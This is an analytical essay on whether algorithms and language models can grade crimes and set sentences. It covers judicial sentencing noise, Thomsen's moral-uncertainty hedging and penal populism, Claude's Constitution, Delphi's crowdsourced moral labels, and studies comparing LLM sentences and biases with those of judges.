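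The best-known experiment is *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Fifty federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same 20 case files and said what sentence they would impose. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Sentences for a bank robber ranged from five to 18 years, and for a heroin dealer from one to 10. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

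A later experiment, published by Kevin Clancy and colleagues in 1981, gives a better idea of the typical disagreement than the extremes among fifty judges, which exaggerate it. They asked 208 federal judges to sentence the defendants in sixteen invented cases. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein calculate that the average prison term was seven years and that two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years over the same defendant. About half of the variance between judges came from some being harsher overall. Most of the rest came from judges being harsh on some cases and lenient on others, which correcting each judge's average would not remove.

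Judges who fill in a form hear no lawyers and face no defendant, so they may answer more carelessly than they sentence. Real courts provide a check, because many assign cases at random, which gives judges similar mixes of cases over time. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) used this to compare federal judges in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. This gap is much smaller than in the experiments, partly because comparing averages misses differences that cancel out, as when a judge is harsh on fraud but lenient on drugs.

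Binding federal sentencing guidelines then reduced the difference to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–1993. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang later found that the differences between judges had doubled. Thomsen counts guidelines as a simple kind of algorithm, so these findings are fairly direct evidence that a program would make sentences more consistent.

But consistent sentences can be consistently wrong. Suppose the just sentence for a certain robbery is four years, and judges give five on average with a standard deviation of two. Statisticians often measure error as the average squared miss, which equals the square of the average's error plus the variance:

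1² + 2² = 5

A program that gives every robber the same sentence has no variance, so its mean squared error is lower than the judges' 5 if that sentence is within √5, or about 2.2 years, of the just sentence of four years. If it always gives six years, its error is 2² = 4, so it does better than the judges even though every robber gets two years too many. If it always gives seven, its error is 3² = 9, and the judges do better.

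So if judges vary widely, a program can be badly wrong and still come closer to the just sentence by this measure, which supports premise 1. However, squared error counts a year too many the same as a year too few, while Thomsen notes that on many theories of just sentencing, punishing too much is worse. Courts could also reduce the variance without a machine by averaging the sentences of three judges who decided independently. The variance would fall from 4 to 1.33 and the error from 5 to 2.33, which is lower than the six-year program's error.

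Premise 1 covers only a "properly designed" program. If that means a program that contains the right theory of just sentencing, the premise is very plausible, but the argument then depends on whether anyone can supply that theory.

### When theories of punishment disagree

Philosophers don't agree on the right theory, and Thomsen doesn't claim to know it. Programming a machine with the theory that seems most likely to be true can go badly. He gives the example of a judge who is 55% confident in a theory under which one sentence is very slightly better than another, and 45% confident in a theory under which that same sentence is horrendous. It seems reckless of her to impose that sentence, even though the theory she finds more likely favors it.

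Thomsen suggests that the program should instead combine several theories, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. He imagines three theories with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, under which the right sentence is 30, 180 and 135 days respectively. The weighted average is 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135, or about 101 days.

He says this simple average assumes that each day of deviation from a theory's preferred sentence is equally bad, whichever the theory. But on that assumption the best sentence is 135 days, which differs from the three theories' preferred sentences by 61 days on average, compared with 64 for a sentence of 101 days. The average is best if the badness of a deviation grows with the square of its length. If a day too many is twice as bad as a day too few, the best sentence is 30 days. The same theories and probabilities can therefore give 30, 101 or 135 days,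 depending on how deviations are weighed.

Thomsen recognises that a proper version would need each theory's own account of how bad the misses are. He draws on a general principle called maximising expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" is how good an option is according to a theory. For each option, one multiplies every theory's score by one's confidence that the theory is true and adds up the results. One then chooses the option with the highest total.

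Suppose a court is choosing between prison sentences of two, four and six years for a robber. It has a credence of 0.6 in a desert theory, which matches punishment to the seriousness of the crime, and 0.4 in a prevention theory, which aims only to reduce future crime. The prevention theory favours a short sentence, perhaps because he would lose his job and family during a long one and come out more dangerous.

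| Sentence | Desert score | Prevention score | Total | Total with prevention scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| 4 years | 10 | 7 | **8.8** | 20 |
| 6 years | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 |

Four years has the highest total, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. But the scale from 1 to 10 is not part of the prevention theory. If we multiply the theory's scores by five, to 50, 35 and 5, the sentences stay in the same order, and the gap in score between two and four years is still half the gap between four and six. Only the units have changed, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Yet two years now has the highest total, 22.4, compared with 20 for four years.

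To add up the scores, the court needs a common unit, which means knowing how much prevention matters as much as one point of desert. Nobody has supplied that exchange rate. The court doesn't need the exact rate, because two years scores higher than four only if a point on the original prevention scale is worth more than three points of desert. The judge who hedges needs a common unit too, because calling one theory's difference very slight and the other's horrendous already compares them.

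Philosophers of moral uncertainty have several replies. In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose rescaling the scores of theories that lack a common unit so that each theory's scores have the same variance. This gives every theory equal influence before the scores are weighted by the credence in each theory. The rescaling also cancels the effect of multiplying a theory's scores by five, so four years ranks first in both versions of the example.

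However, the variance depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a sentence of forty years, which scores −90 for desert and 0 for prevention. Both theories rank it last, but it greatly increases the variance of the desert scores. Rescaling then shrinks the desert theory's preference for four years over two, so two years now wins. A court could avoid this by using the same list of possible sentences in every case, but it would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

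Christian Tarsney argued in 2018 that theories can have a common unit if they share enough principles. Two desert theories might agree about everything except whether previous convictions increase blame, and we could then use the parts they agree on to compare them. This could help a court choose among desert theories, but it helps less in choosing between desert and prevention, which have much less in common.

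Stefan Riedener argued in 2019 that the exchange rate results from careful reflection about what to do when one is uncertain, and is not a fact to be discovered. If a legislature with the credences in the example thought hard and judged two and four years equally good, it would have settled on a rate of three to one. This is probably the most practical answer for a sentencing program, but people would have to judge the hard cases before the machine could calculate anything.

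Other methods need no common unit. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend following the theory one finds most credible, which gives four years here because the desert theory has a credence of 0.6. But if we divide the desert theory into two versions with credences of 0.3 each, the prevention theory has the highest credence, at 0.4, and the answer is two years. MacAskill has also suggested treating theories that only rank options as voters. Voting gives four years in the example, but it ignores how much better one sentence is than another under each theory, and taking that into account was the reason for hedging.

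Thomsen says that the principle faces serious theoretical challenges and that he is only illustrating a promising approach. He thinks machines are better suited to it than judges, and they are better at the arithmetic. But people have to supply the credences, the scores and the exchange rate, and changing any of these can change a sentence by years.

### Penal populism

In practice, governments would choose the theory for a sentencing program, which is what worries Thomsen most. He describes a trend towards harsher punishment in recent decades and blames much of it on penal populism, in which politicians win support by appealing to the punitive attitudes of a poorly informed public. In some countries, perhaps many, judges have used their discretion to soften the effects. A program built under the same political pressure would probably contain a theory at least as harsh as current law, and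 judges could no longer soften its effects.

American drug sentencing shows how this can happen even without software. In 1986, Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the federal sentencing guidelines adopted this 100-to-1 ratio. While the guidelines were binding, they made judges more consistent with one another and spread the ratio to every federal court. In 2007, after the guidelines had become advisory, the Supreme Court ruled that judges who disagreed with the ratio could give shorter sentences. Congress reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1 in 2010.

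Freedom to depart from the guidelines therefore increased the differences between judges, but it also let them correct a rule that many of them thought unjust. A program that nobody could override would remove both the differences and the ability to correct such a rule. If judges still decide on mitigation, as Thomsen expects, they could still soften sentences by finding mitigating circumstances more often, but they would then differ from one another again.

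Penal populism is a weaker objection where an independent body would write the program, or where judges are harsher than the public would be if it knew the facts of the case. The objection also applies to mandatory minimum sentences, which politicians can pass without any program. Still, Thomsen concludes that because of penal populism we may be morally obliged not to try to build a sentencing program, even though a good one would be desirable. He compares us to a professor who ought to agree to review a paper but knows she won't deliver the review on time if she agrees.

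### Principles written by a developer

The companies that make language models also write down moral principles for them. Anthropic uses a long document of such principles to train its model Claude. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reported in January 2026 that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. In the new version, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, with strict rules for only a few things that Claude must never do.

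The document includes eight considerations for deciding how much weight to give a potential harm. They are meant to guide Claude's own conduct, such as whether to help with a risky request, not to grade other people's crimes, but most of them resemble something that courts consider.

| What Claude should consider | Nearest equivalent in sentencing |
|---|---|
| How likely the action is to cause harm | The risk the offender created |
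| What difference Claude's action makes, for example if the information is freely available | Almost none: a thief is not excused because someone else would have taken the purse |
| How severe and how reversible the harm is | Harm |
| How many people it affects | Harm |
| Whether Claude causes the harm directly or helps someone else to cause it | The offender's part in the crime |
| Whether the person harmed consented | Whether there was a wrong at all |
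| How responsible Claude is, for example if someone deceived it | Culpability |
| How vulnerable the people involved are | Harm, and culpability if the offender chose a vulnerable victim |

Anthropic compares two locksmiths to illustrate the difference between causing harm and helping someone else cause it. One breaks into a house, and the other teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks into a house. The locksmith who breaks in is more culpable, even if both acted wrongly.

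The list does not include any weights. If someone asks Claude to compare the robbery at knifepoint with the fraud on the pensioner, the list makes both the lost savings and the risk from the knife relevant, but it doesn't specify how likely a stabbing has to be before it outweighs the savings. The answer therefore depends on judgement the model acquired in training, which nobody can work out from the document. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

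This makes the constitution less transparent than a program of Thomsen's kind. When Anthropic described an earlier version in 2023, it said that one advantage of written principles is that people can easily specify, inspect and understand them. That is still true of the principles, but people have to ask Claude to find out what it will conclude about a particular fraud.

Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, while judgement copes better with situations nobody foresaw. It thinks rules make most sense where errors are so serious that people must be able to predict and evaluate the decisions. Prison sentences seem to fit that description, so by Anthropic's own reasoning, a court should probably prefer something closer to Thomsen's hand-written program.

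Anthropic expects to keep revising Claude's constitution, and thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. Continued revision is sensible for a product that changes quickly, but in a court, two people who committed the same fraud could get different sentences because a company updated a document between their hearings.

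## Can a machine learn from people which acts are worse?

A principle such as "consider how severe the harm is" doesn't set how much weight each harm should get, so a machine needs another source for the weights. The bottom-up approach takes them from human judgements, such as the ratings people are paid to give short descriptions of acts, the sentences courts have passed, or the ordinary writing on which companies train language models. All three sources also reflect things other than seriousness.

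### Ratings from paid workers

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short moral judgement. It returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced Delphi, describes the model's training data. The data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The researchers took these from existing datasets and kept the labels that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had given. About 1.5 million come from one collection on everyday social norms. The rest come from short moral stories, posts about social groups and clear-cut ethical examples, and none of the sources is a collection of criminal cases.

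The researchers started from a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An earlier project had already trained it on common-sense questions, which helps because a judge of acts has to know, for instance, that a live socket is dangerous. Training on the Norm Bank then adjusted the parameters to make the crowdworkers' answers more probable, which means making this sum as small as possible over all the examples:

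loss = −Σ log p(judgement | situation)

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' label on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. GPT-4, without special training, matched 79.5%. The older GPT-3 matched 60.2%, but 82.8% when the prompt included some examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably comes from being trained on the kind of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi also reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data, which suggests that most of the test was easy.

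Delphi can take some account of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its answers about money were less sensible. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. A machine that grades thefts and frauds has to judge sums of money more sensibly.

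Delphi also gave visitors to the website racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the institute added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it struggled with acts that might be unlawful. Being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might, and many people would excuse a parent who steals to feed hungry children. Courts routinely have to judge such excuses because they affect culpability.

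### What a single label hides

Suppose 100 people read about a man who helped his dying wife to end her life, and 55 of them call his act wrong and 45 do not. If a dataset records only the majority's answer, it labels the act "wrong". A machine that answers "wrong" then scores 100% on this case, even though 45 of the 100 people did not give that answer. If its answer were scored against each person's separately, it would get 55%, the highest score any single answer could get.

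The loss function shows what the machine learns from each kind of data. Let p be the probability it gives to "wrong". If the dataset keeps all 100 answers, the loss is

−(55 log p + 45 log(1 − p))

which is smallest when p = 0.55, so the machine can learn how divided people are. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, the loss is −log p, which is smallest when p = 1. Training then pushes the machine towards certainty about a case on which people are almost evenly split. A machine that has learned the split still hides it if it prints only the likeliest answer.

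Even a perfectly learned p measures only how many people condemn an act, not how strongly they condemn it, so it does not measure seriousness. Perhaps 98 people in 100 would say that pushing into a queue is wrong, and as many would say the same of killing a man for his watch. Both acts would then get p = 0.98, while the assisted death gets 0.55, far below the queue-jumping.

### Average opinion and ethics

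*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy", with Delphi as its main example. One objection is that many of the situations in the data come from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Another is that most of the crowdworkers are white Americans, in the datasets that describe them.

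The labels also mix several kinds of judgement. Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee while pregnant. Someone with an allergy who drinks soy milk may be foolish, but wrongs nobody. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, because some psychologists see no coherent distinction between convention and morality. A criminal court needs that distinction, and a machine trained on these labels would have trouble making it.

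Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi does more than describe opinion. Readers can make up their own minds after seeing a survey in which 55% of Americans disapprove of an act, but a machine that answers "it's wrong" tells them what to think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), their first response to Delphi, adds that a verdict can't include conflicting judgements the way a description of people's views can.

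They also deny that average opinion can substitute for ethics, because people revise their norms by arguing about them, and a machine that averages past answers takes no part in the argument. A machine trained on the 1977 American crime survey, for instance, would still repeat its respondents' disapproval of homosexuality.

In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements, without endorsing them. They still defend learning from examples, because researchers who write rules have to choose the principles themselves, while learning from many people reduces the researchers' influence but doesn't remove it.

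Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that moral principles could be found by studying the judgements people make about cases. He later argued that principles must sometimes correct common judgements as well as be drawn from them. Jiang and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid, in which a machine learns from the public while explicit constraints correct shared prejudices.

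A hybrid of learned judgments and written constraints could reduce some of the prejudice, but someone has to write the constraints, and people disagree about those too. The hybrid does less to address the objection that Delphi gives verdicts. It would help if Delphi's answers took the form "about 55% of American raters would call this wrong", which is what it has learned. Users could then treat the answers as evidence about opinion, though a court would still have to decide how much opinion should count.

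### Past sentences

Prison terms are already numbers, which makes court records seem a better source for grading, but the terms also reflect things other than seriousness. Thomsen objects that training on court records would reproduce courts' harshness.

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 82,138 Chinese criminal cases, each pairing a written account of the facts with the prison term the judge imposed. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 80% of the cases, used 10% to check progress and kept 10% for the final test. They also tested it on 1,698 cases from another dataset.

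For each case, the model writes an analysis and lists the factors that bear on the sentence. It can search statutes, legal books, earlier judgments and local sentencing guidelines, and it then gives a prison term. Each attempt earns a reward:

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

O is 1 if the predicted term falls in the same band as the judge's, and 0 otherwise. The ten bands range from six months or less to more than ten years. A larger language model assigns P, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the listed factors fit the facts. Training increases the likelihood of the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards.

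The table shows how often several methods chose the judge's band.

| Method | Main test | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning step by step, no training on cases | 20.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, answering directly | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with ordinary training on the cases | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| A classifier that only looks at which words appear | 42.1% | 33.2% |
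| Chen and colleagues' system | 46.2% | 44.3% |

The best system therefore chooses a different band from the judge more than half the time. It beats the word-based classifier by only four percentage points on the main test but by eleven on the second dataset, so looking up the law and reasoning about the facts seem to generalize better to new cases. No system could score 100%, because judges would often choose different bands for the same case.

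This scoring method treats all errors alike. If the judge gave ten months, predictions of 13 months and 12 years both earn O = 0, although 13 months is nearly right. The accuracy figures therefore can't show how far off the wrong answers were, or whether the system usually gives longer terms to worse crimes.

One of the cases shows that a system can learn more than seriousness from sentences. A man named Deng in Hunan province defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber he was selling. Hunan's guidelines class that sum as "huge", which puts the sentence between three and ten years. Deng confessed and repaid the money, and the victim forgave him, so the court gave him three years. Chen and colleagues' system got this right. An older system suggested one to two years because it missed the local threshold.

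The threshold partly reflects harm, though a province chose the exact figure. The confession and the forgiveness came after Deng committed the fraud, so they can't have changed how wrong it was. If a second man committed the same fraud and never confessed, a system trained on sentences would learn to predict a longer sentence for him. That prediction would be correct, but the longer sentence wouldn't mean that his fraud was more serious.

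Chen and colleagues also left out cases that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term, and cases with several charges. These choices make the task manageable and follow earlier research. But the remaining cases include neither the crimes that courts punish most heavily nor many of the mildest, so a machine trained on them has little basis for placing either on a scale.

### General text

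Language models learn from general text by predicting the next word. This text includes news reports, court judgments, novels and online arguments, so it covers far more kinds of wrongdoing than any set of ratings. Developers then hire people to rate the models' replies and train the models further on those ratings, which makes it hard to tell how much of a moral answer comes from the text and how much from the raters.

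In an early study from 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated strongly with people's ratings, at 0.95. The scenarios, taken from published psychological studies, ranged from yelling at a server to harming someone.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the models did well because similar sentences were common in their training data. They changed a few letters or words in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and ran each scenario ten times through four models: GPT-3.5, a small version of GPT-4, Llama-3.1 70b, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology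 experiments.

On the original scenarios, the models' correlations with people were between 0.97 and 0.99. On the reworded ones, they fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change:

| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
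| Executing → laying off a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 → 0.04 | −4.00 → −3.61 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4's by 0.42. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed by about 1.2 points, and they also followed a different pattern from people's. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to similar wording than to similar meaning.

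A model might mistake the stranger new scenarios, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, for typing errors, although the prompt warned that odd wording was not an error. The scenario about shaving an old man is not odd. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well notice such changes. But a high correlation on familiar scenarios doesn't show that they do, so Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against people again for every new use. The outcome of a criminal case can depend on one word, such as whether someone took a car "with" or "without" the owner's consent.

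A high overall match can mislead in another way. *On the Concept of Violence* (Stellato, Lancia and colleagues, 2026) compared how about 3,300 listeners of an Italian radio programme and 16 fairly small open models classified each of 22 acts as "violence", "non-violence" or "depends". Listeners answered "violence" 72.3% of the time, and the models 71.9%.

Despite these totals, the models and the listeners disagreed widely about particular acts. About 91% of listeners called it violence to insult someone on social media, privately or publicly, but only half the models did. When a television host cut off a guest who was about to call for the killing of a category of people, 81% of the models called this violence, compared with only 27% of listeners. The models also answered "depends" less often than the listeners did (9.4% of answers, compared with 13.9%).

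Two of the models labelled all 22 acts as violence. They matched the listeners' majority on 17 of them, or 77%, while the best model matched 18. So a model can score almost as well as the best one without distinguishing between any of the acts. The listeners chose to take part and may not be typical Italians, and larger models may do better, but the score would have this weakness with any sample.

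### Grading or only sorting?

To give crimes moral weights, a machine has to judge how wrong each act is, not only whether it is wrong. Delphi's short answers mostly don't indicate how wrong an act is. In a figure that Talat and colleagues reproduce from the 2021 preprint, Delphi gives the same answer, "It's wrong", to killing a bear and to exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child.

Schröder and colleagues include ratings for each act. In the original scenarios, people's average ratings for the wrongful acts ranged from about −2 to −3.5, while GPT-4's were all between −3.47 and −4. For example, people gave −1.96 to whipping a pony for breaking loose and −3.49 to shaking a crying baby so hard that it suffered brain damage and nearly died. GPT-4 gave them −3.58 and −4, respectively.

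The 0.99 correlation between GPT-4's average ratings and people's across all 30 scenarios comes mostly from telling good acts from bad ones. For thirteen of the wrongful acts taken by themselves, the correlation is only about 0.55. Correlations usually fall when the range is narrower, and thirteen acts is a small sample. But the narrower range is the one that matters to a sentencing court, which hardly ever has to compare a wrongful act with a good one.

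People's ratings are not an ideal benchmark for grading either. On average, people rated executing surrendering troops −2.49 and closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour −2.36. GPT-4 separated the two acts more, rating them −4 and −3.47. The scale stops at −4, so respondents could not rate an execution a thousand times worse than bad manners, and some may have excused the killing as an act of war. A machine trained on the human averages would learn to rate the two acts as about equally serious.

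*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity. The frauds range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. The offender is a stranger or the witness's acquaintance, friend or relative. The researchers gave 1,296 prompts to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and required a yes or a no. A third of the prompts asked whether it is right to report the crime, a third whether people do report it, and a third whether the model itself would.

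For all six models, "yes" became more common as crimes got worse and less common the closer the offender was to the witness. The size of the effect depended on the question. When the question was whether reporting is right, the median share of "yes" answers was above 0.9 for every model, so severity could make little difference. When the question was whether people do report, the share was around 0.5 and varied much more. The models' answers about what they would do themselves resembled their answers about what is right.

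So the models had picked up some information about severity, but their answers to a question about right and wrong mostly didn't reflect it. The share of "yes" answers is also a poor measure of seriousness. A burglary is equally serious whether the burglar is the witness's brother or a stranger, but the witness owes a brother more loyalty. The study also doesn't establish whether the predictions about people are accurate. In its small pilot, four annotators judged whether someone should report each crime, not whether people do.

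An experiment with money in *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of sorting. One player divides 30 points with another while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can pay up to 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated observers, which they made by giving personas to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

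People punished more often as the division became more unequal. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points and gave 14, then stayed high and roughly flat up to a division of 20 to 10, which suggests that they treated unfairness as a yes-or-no matter. The models also took less account of how much the observer had to give up to punish, though the two that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer to people on this. Since observers could only take everything or nothing, the game can't show whether the models would have chosen milder penalties for milder unfairness.

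None of these studies asked a model how many times worse one crime is than another, as Sellin and Wolfgang asked their raters. Designers could train a machine on comparisons instead. One of the datasets that Talat and colleagues list among Delphi's sources records which of two acts raters thought less ethical, and the 2021 version of Delphi could compare acts in pairs. A standard formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into weights:

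chance that a rater picks A as worse than B = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B)

The formula treats agreement about which act is worse as a measure of how much worse it is. If 80 of 100 raters think a burglary is worse than a shoplifting, the burglary gets four times the weight, and if 55 do, it gets 1.2 times. If all 100 agree, no finite ratio fits. Raters would surely all agree that burglary is worse than littering and that murder is worse than littering, so the formula can't show how much worse murder is. To learn that, a machine needs raters to estimate how much worse one act is than another. In the crime surveys, people agreed much less about those estimates than about the order.

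## Do language models sentence as judges do?

A judge has to sentence a burglar even if nobody can say how many times worse burglary is than shoplifting. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked language models for sentences instead of seriousness weights, and compared the models' sentences with those judges gave.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon compared the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). They prompted the models with only the task (zero-shot), with the task and some worked examples (few-shot), and with an instruction to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

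The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model was also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically were. Perry and colleagues suggest that properly prompted models "can deliver more accurate sentencing decisions than human judges".

They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence in either case, so they use "accurate" to mean close to the judges' average. They call this average a conservative benchmark, and argue that a model that comes closer to it than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

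### Closer to the average than the judges

If five judges read the same case and give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, their average is 8 years, and they are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 years away from it, or 2.4 on average. A program that always answers "seven years" is only one year from the average, so by this benchmark it scores better than the judges do on average, even though it would give the same answer for any crime, including shoplifting. In a test with two cases, a program that had stored two well-chosen numbers would do as well as one that understood both crimes.

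Whether the program is closer to the just sentence depends on what the just sentence is:

| If the just sentence is | The judges miss it on average by | The program misses it by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.0 years | 4 years |
| 6 years | 2.8 years | 1 year |
| 8 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| 11 years | 3.4 years | 4 years |

The program does better in three of the four rows, so Perry and colleagues' argument has some merit. The errors of harsh and lenient judges partly cancel out, so the average of their sentences is never further from the just sentence than the judges are on average. A machine that gave exactly 8 years would therefore do at least as well as the average judge, whatever the just sentence was.

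A machine that is only near the average has no such guarantee. The program that gives a sentence of seven years does worse than the typical judge if the just sentence is longer than nine years and nine months. A just sentence of eleven years is plausible, since it lies between the sentences of two of the five judges. The claim about "any plausible" correct sentence is therefore too strong, although a machine very close to the average can do only slightly worse than the typical judge.

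A mistake that all the judges share remains in their average, so a machine that matches the average gets a perfect score by repeating the mistake. If Thomsen is right that courts punish much too harshly, a machine as severe as the courts would score as accurate on this benchmark, while one that gave just sentences would score as inaccurate.

Much of the program's advantage also comes from averaging, which courts could do without a machine. If courts averaged the sentences of five judges picked at random from a large group with this spread of opinion, the result would typically be about 1.0 years from 8 years, the same as the program's, compared with 2.4 for a single judge. A language model is still much cheaper than four extra judges, and that saving is a fair argument for using one.

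Lower variation is still worth having. If one robber gets four years and another gets twelve for equally serious robberies, at least one of them has a legitimate complaint, even if nobody knows which. Giving both seven years removes that complaint. But proportionality also requires sentences to differ when crimes differ in seriousness, and two cases are far too few to test whether a machine's sentences do.

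### Comparing models with real sentences

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a companion pilot study from the University of Haifa, used real cases and found a strong correlation between the sentences language models predicted and the ones courts had imposed. The predictions were consistent between runs of the same model and between different models.

The models' sentences were also about as severe as the courts'. The correlation alone does not show this, because it would be just as strong if the models had doubled every sentence.

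A much larger test found almost the opposite about severity. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models cases based on 1,100 Chinese judgments and compared the models' prison terms with the real ones. The average difference was about 65 months. As a share of the real sentence, the difference averaged 219%.

An error of 219% on a 12-month sentence is about 26 months. Errors this large must come mainly from sentences that are too long, because even a sentence of zero months is only 100% too low. Hu and colleagues describe the models' decisions as generally several times harsher than the courts'. The percentage exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an error of a few months is a large share of a short sentence.

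The two studies used different cases and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Hu and colleagues mostly tested small or medium-sized models that didn't reason before answering, and they didn't systematically test more elaborate prompts, such as ones that let a model look up relevant material. Before training, Chen and colleagues' small model had similar trouble with Chinese cases, choosing the judge's band in only about a fifth of them.

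The difference may also come from whether the model was given sentencing guidelines or past sentences. Even a model that ranks crimes correctly needs these to match the local level of punishment, and if it has them, its agreement with the courts partly reflects its ability to use them.

### Changing one detail

Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether details that should make no difference affect the sentence. They listed 65 characteristics of the defendant, the victim, the crime and the trial, such as the defendant's sex and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each characteristic, they changed only the relevant words in a judgment, such as "male" to "female". This produced 177,100 versions. They did not vary a characteristic for crimes where it is legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

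On average, changing a characteristic changed the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments. The models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, was set to zero, but some of these changes were still noise because language models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at that setting.

To separate bias from noise, the researchers checked whether the changes went mostly in one direction. They used a regression for each characteristic, which in simplified form is

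ln(sentence in months + 1) = effect of the case + effect of the changed detail + random error

The case effect accounts for everything the versions of a judgment share, so the regression compares each judgment only with its own altered copies. The logarithm keeps a few very long sentences from dominating the result.

Hu and colleagues tested 96 changes this way for each model. At a 10% significance threshold, chance alone would make nine or ten of them look significant, so they also checked whether each model had more significant effects than chance could explain. At a temperature of zero, 14 of 15 models did.

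The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one. Court level was among the characteristics with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so the models may have learned to associate these courts with long sentences and applied that association even when the facts were identical.

Some of the biases resembled those that researchers have found in human courts. When sex or household registration made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences and defendants registered in the countryside tended to get longer ones. Sexual orientation also seems to have affected some models. Chinese judgments hardly ever mention it, so this bias can't come only from court records.

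The models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were also more biased. This makes sense if the judges were biased, because a model that predicts their sentences better will also predict that they punish rural defendants more. This is a problem for any benchmark based on judges' sentences, since a model could improve its score by becoming less fair.

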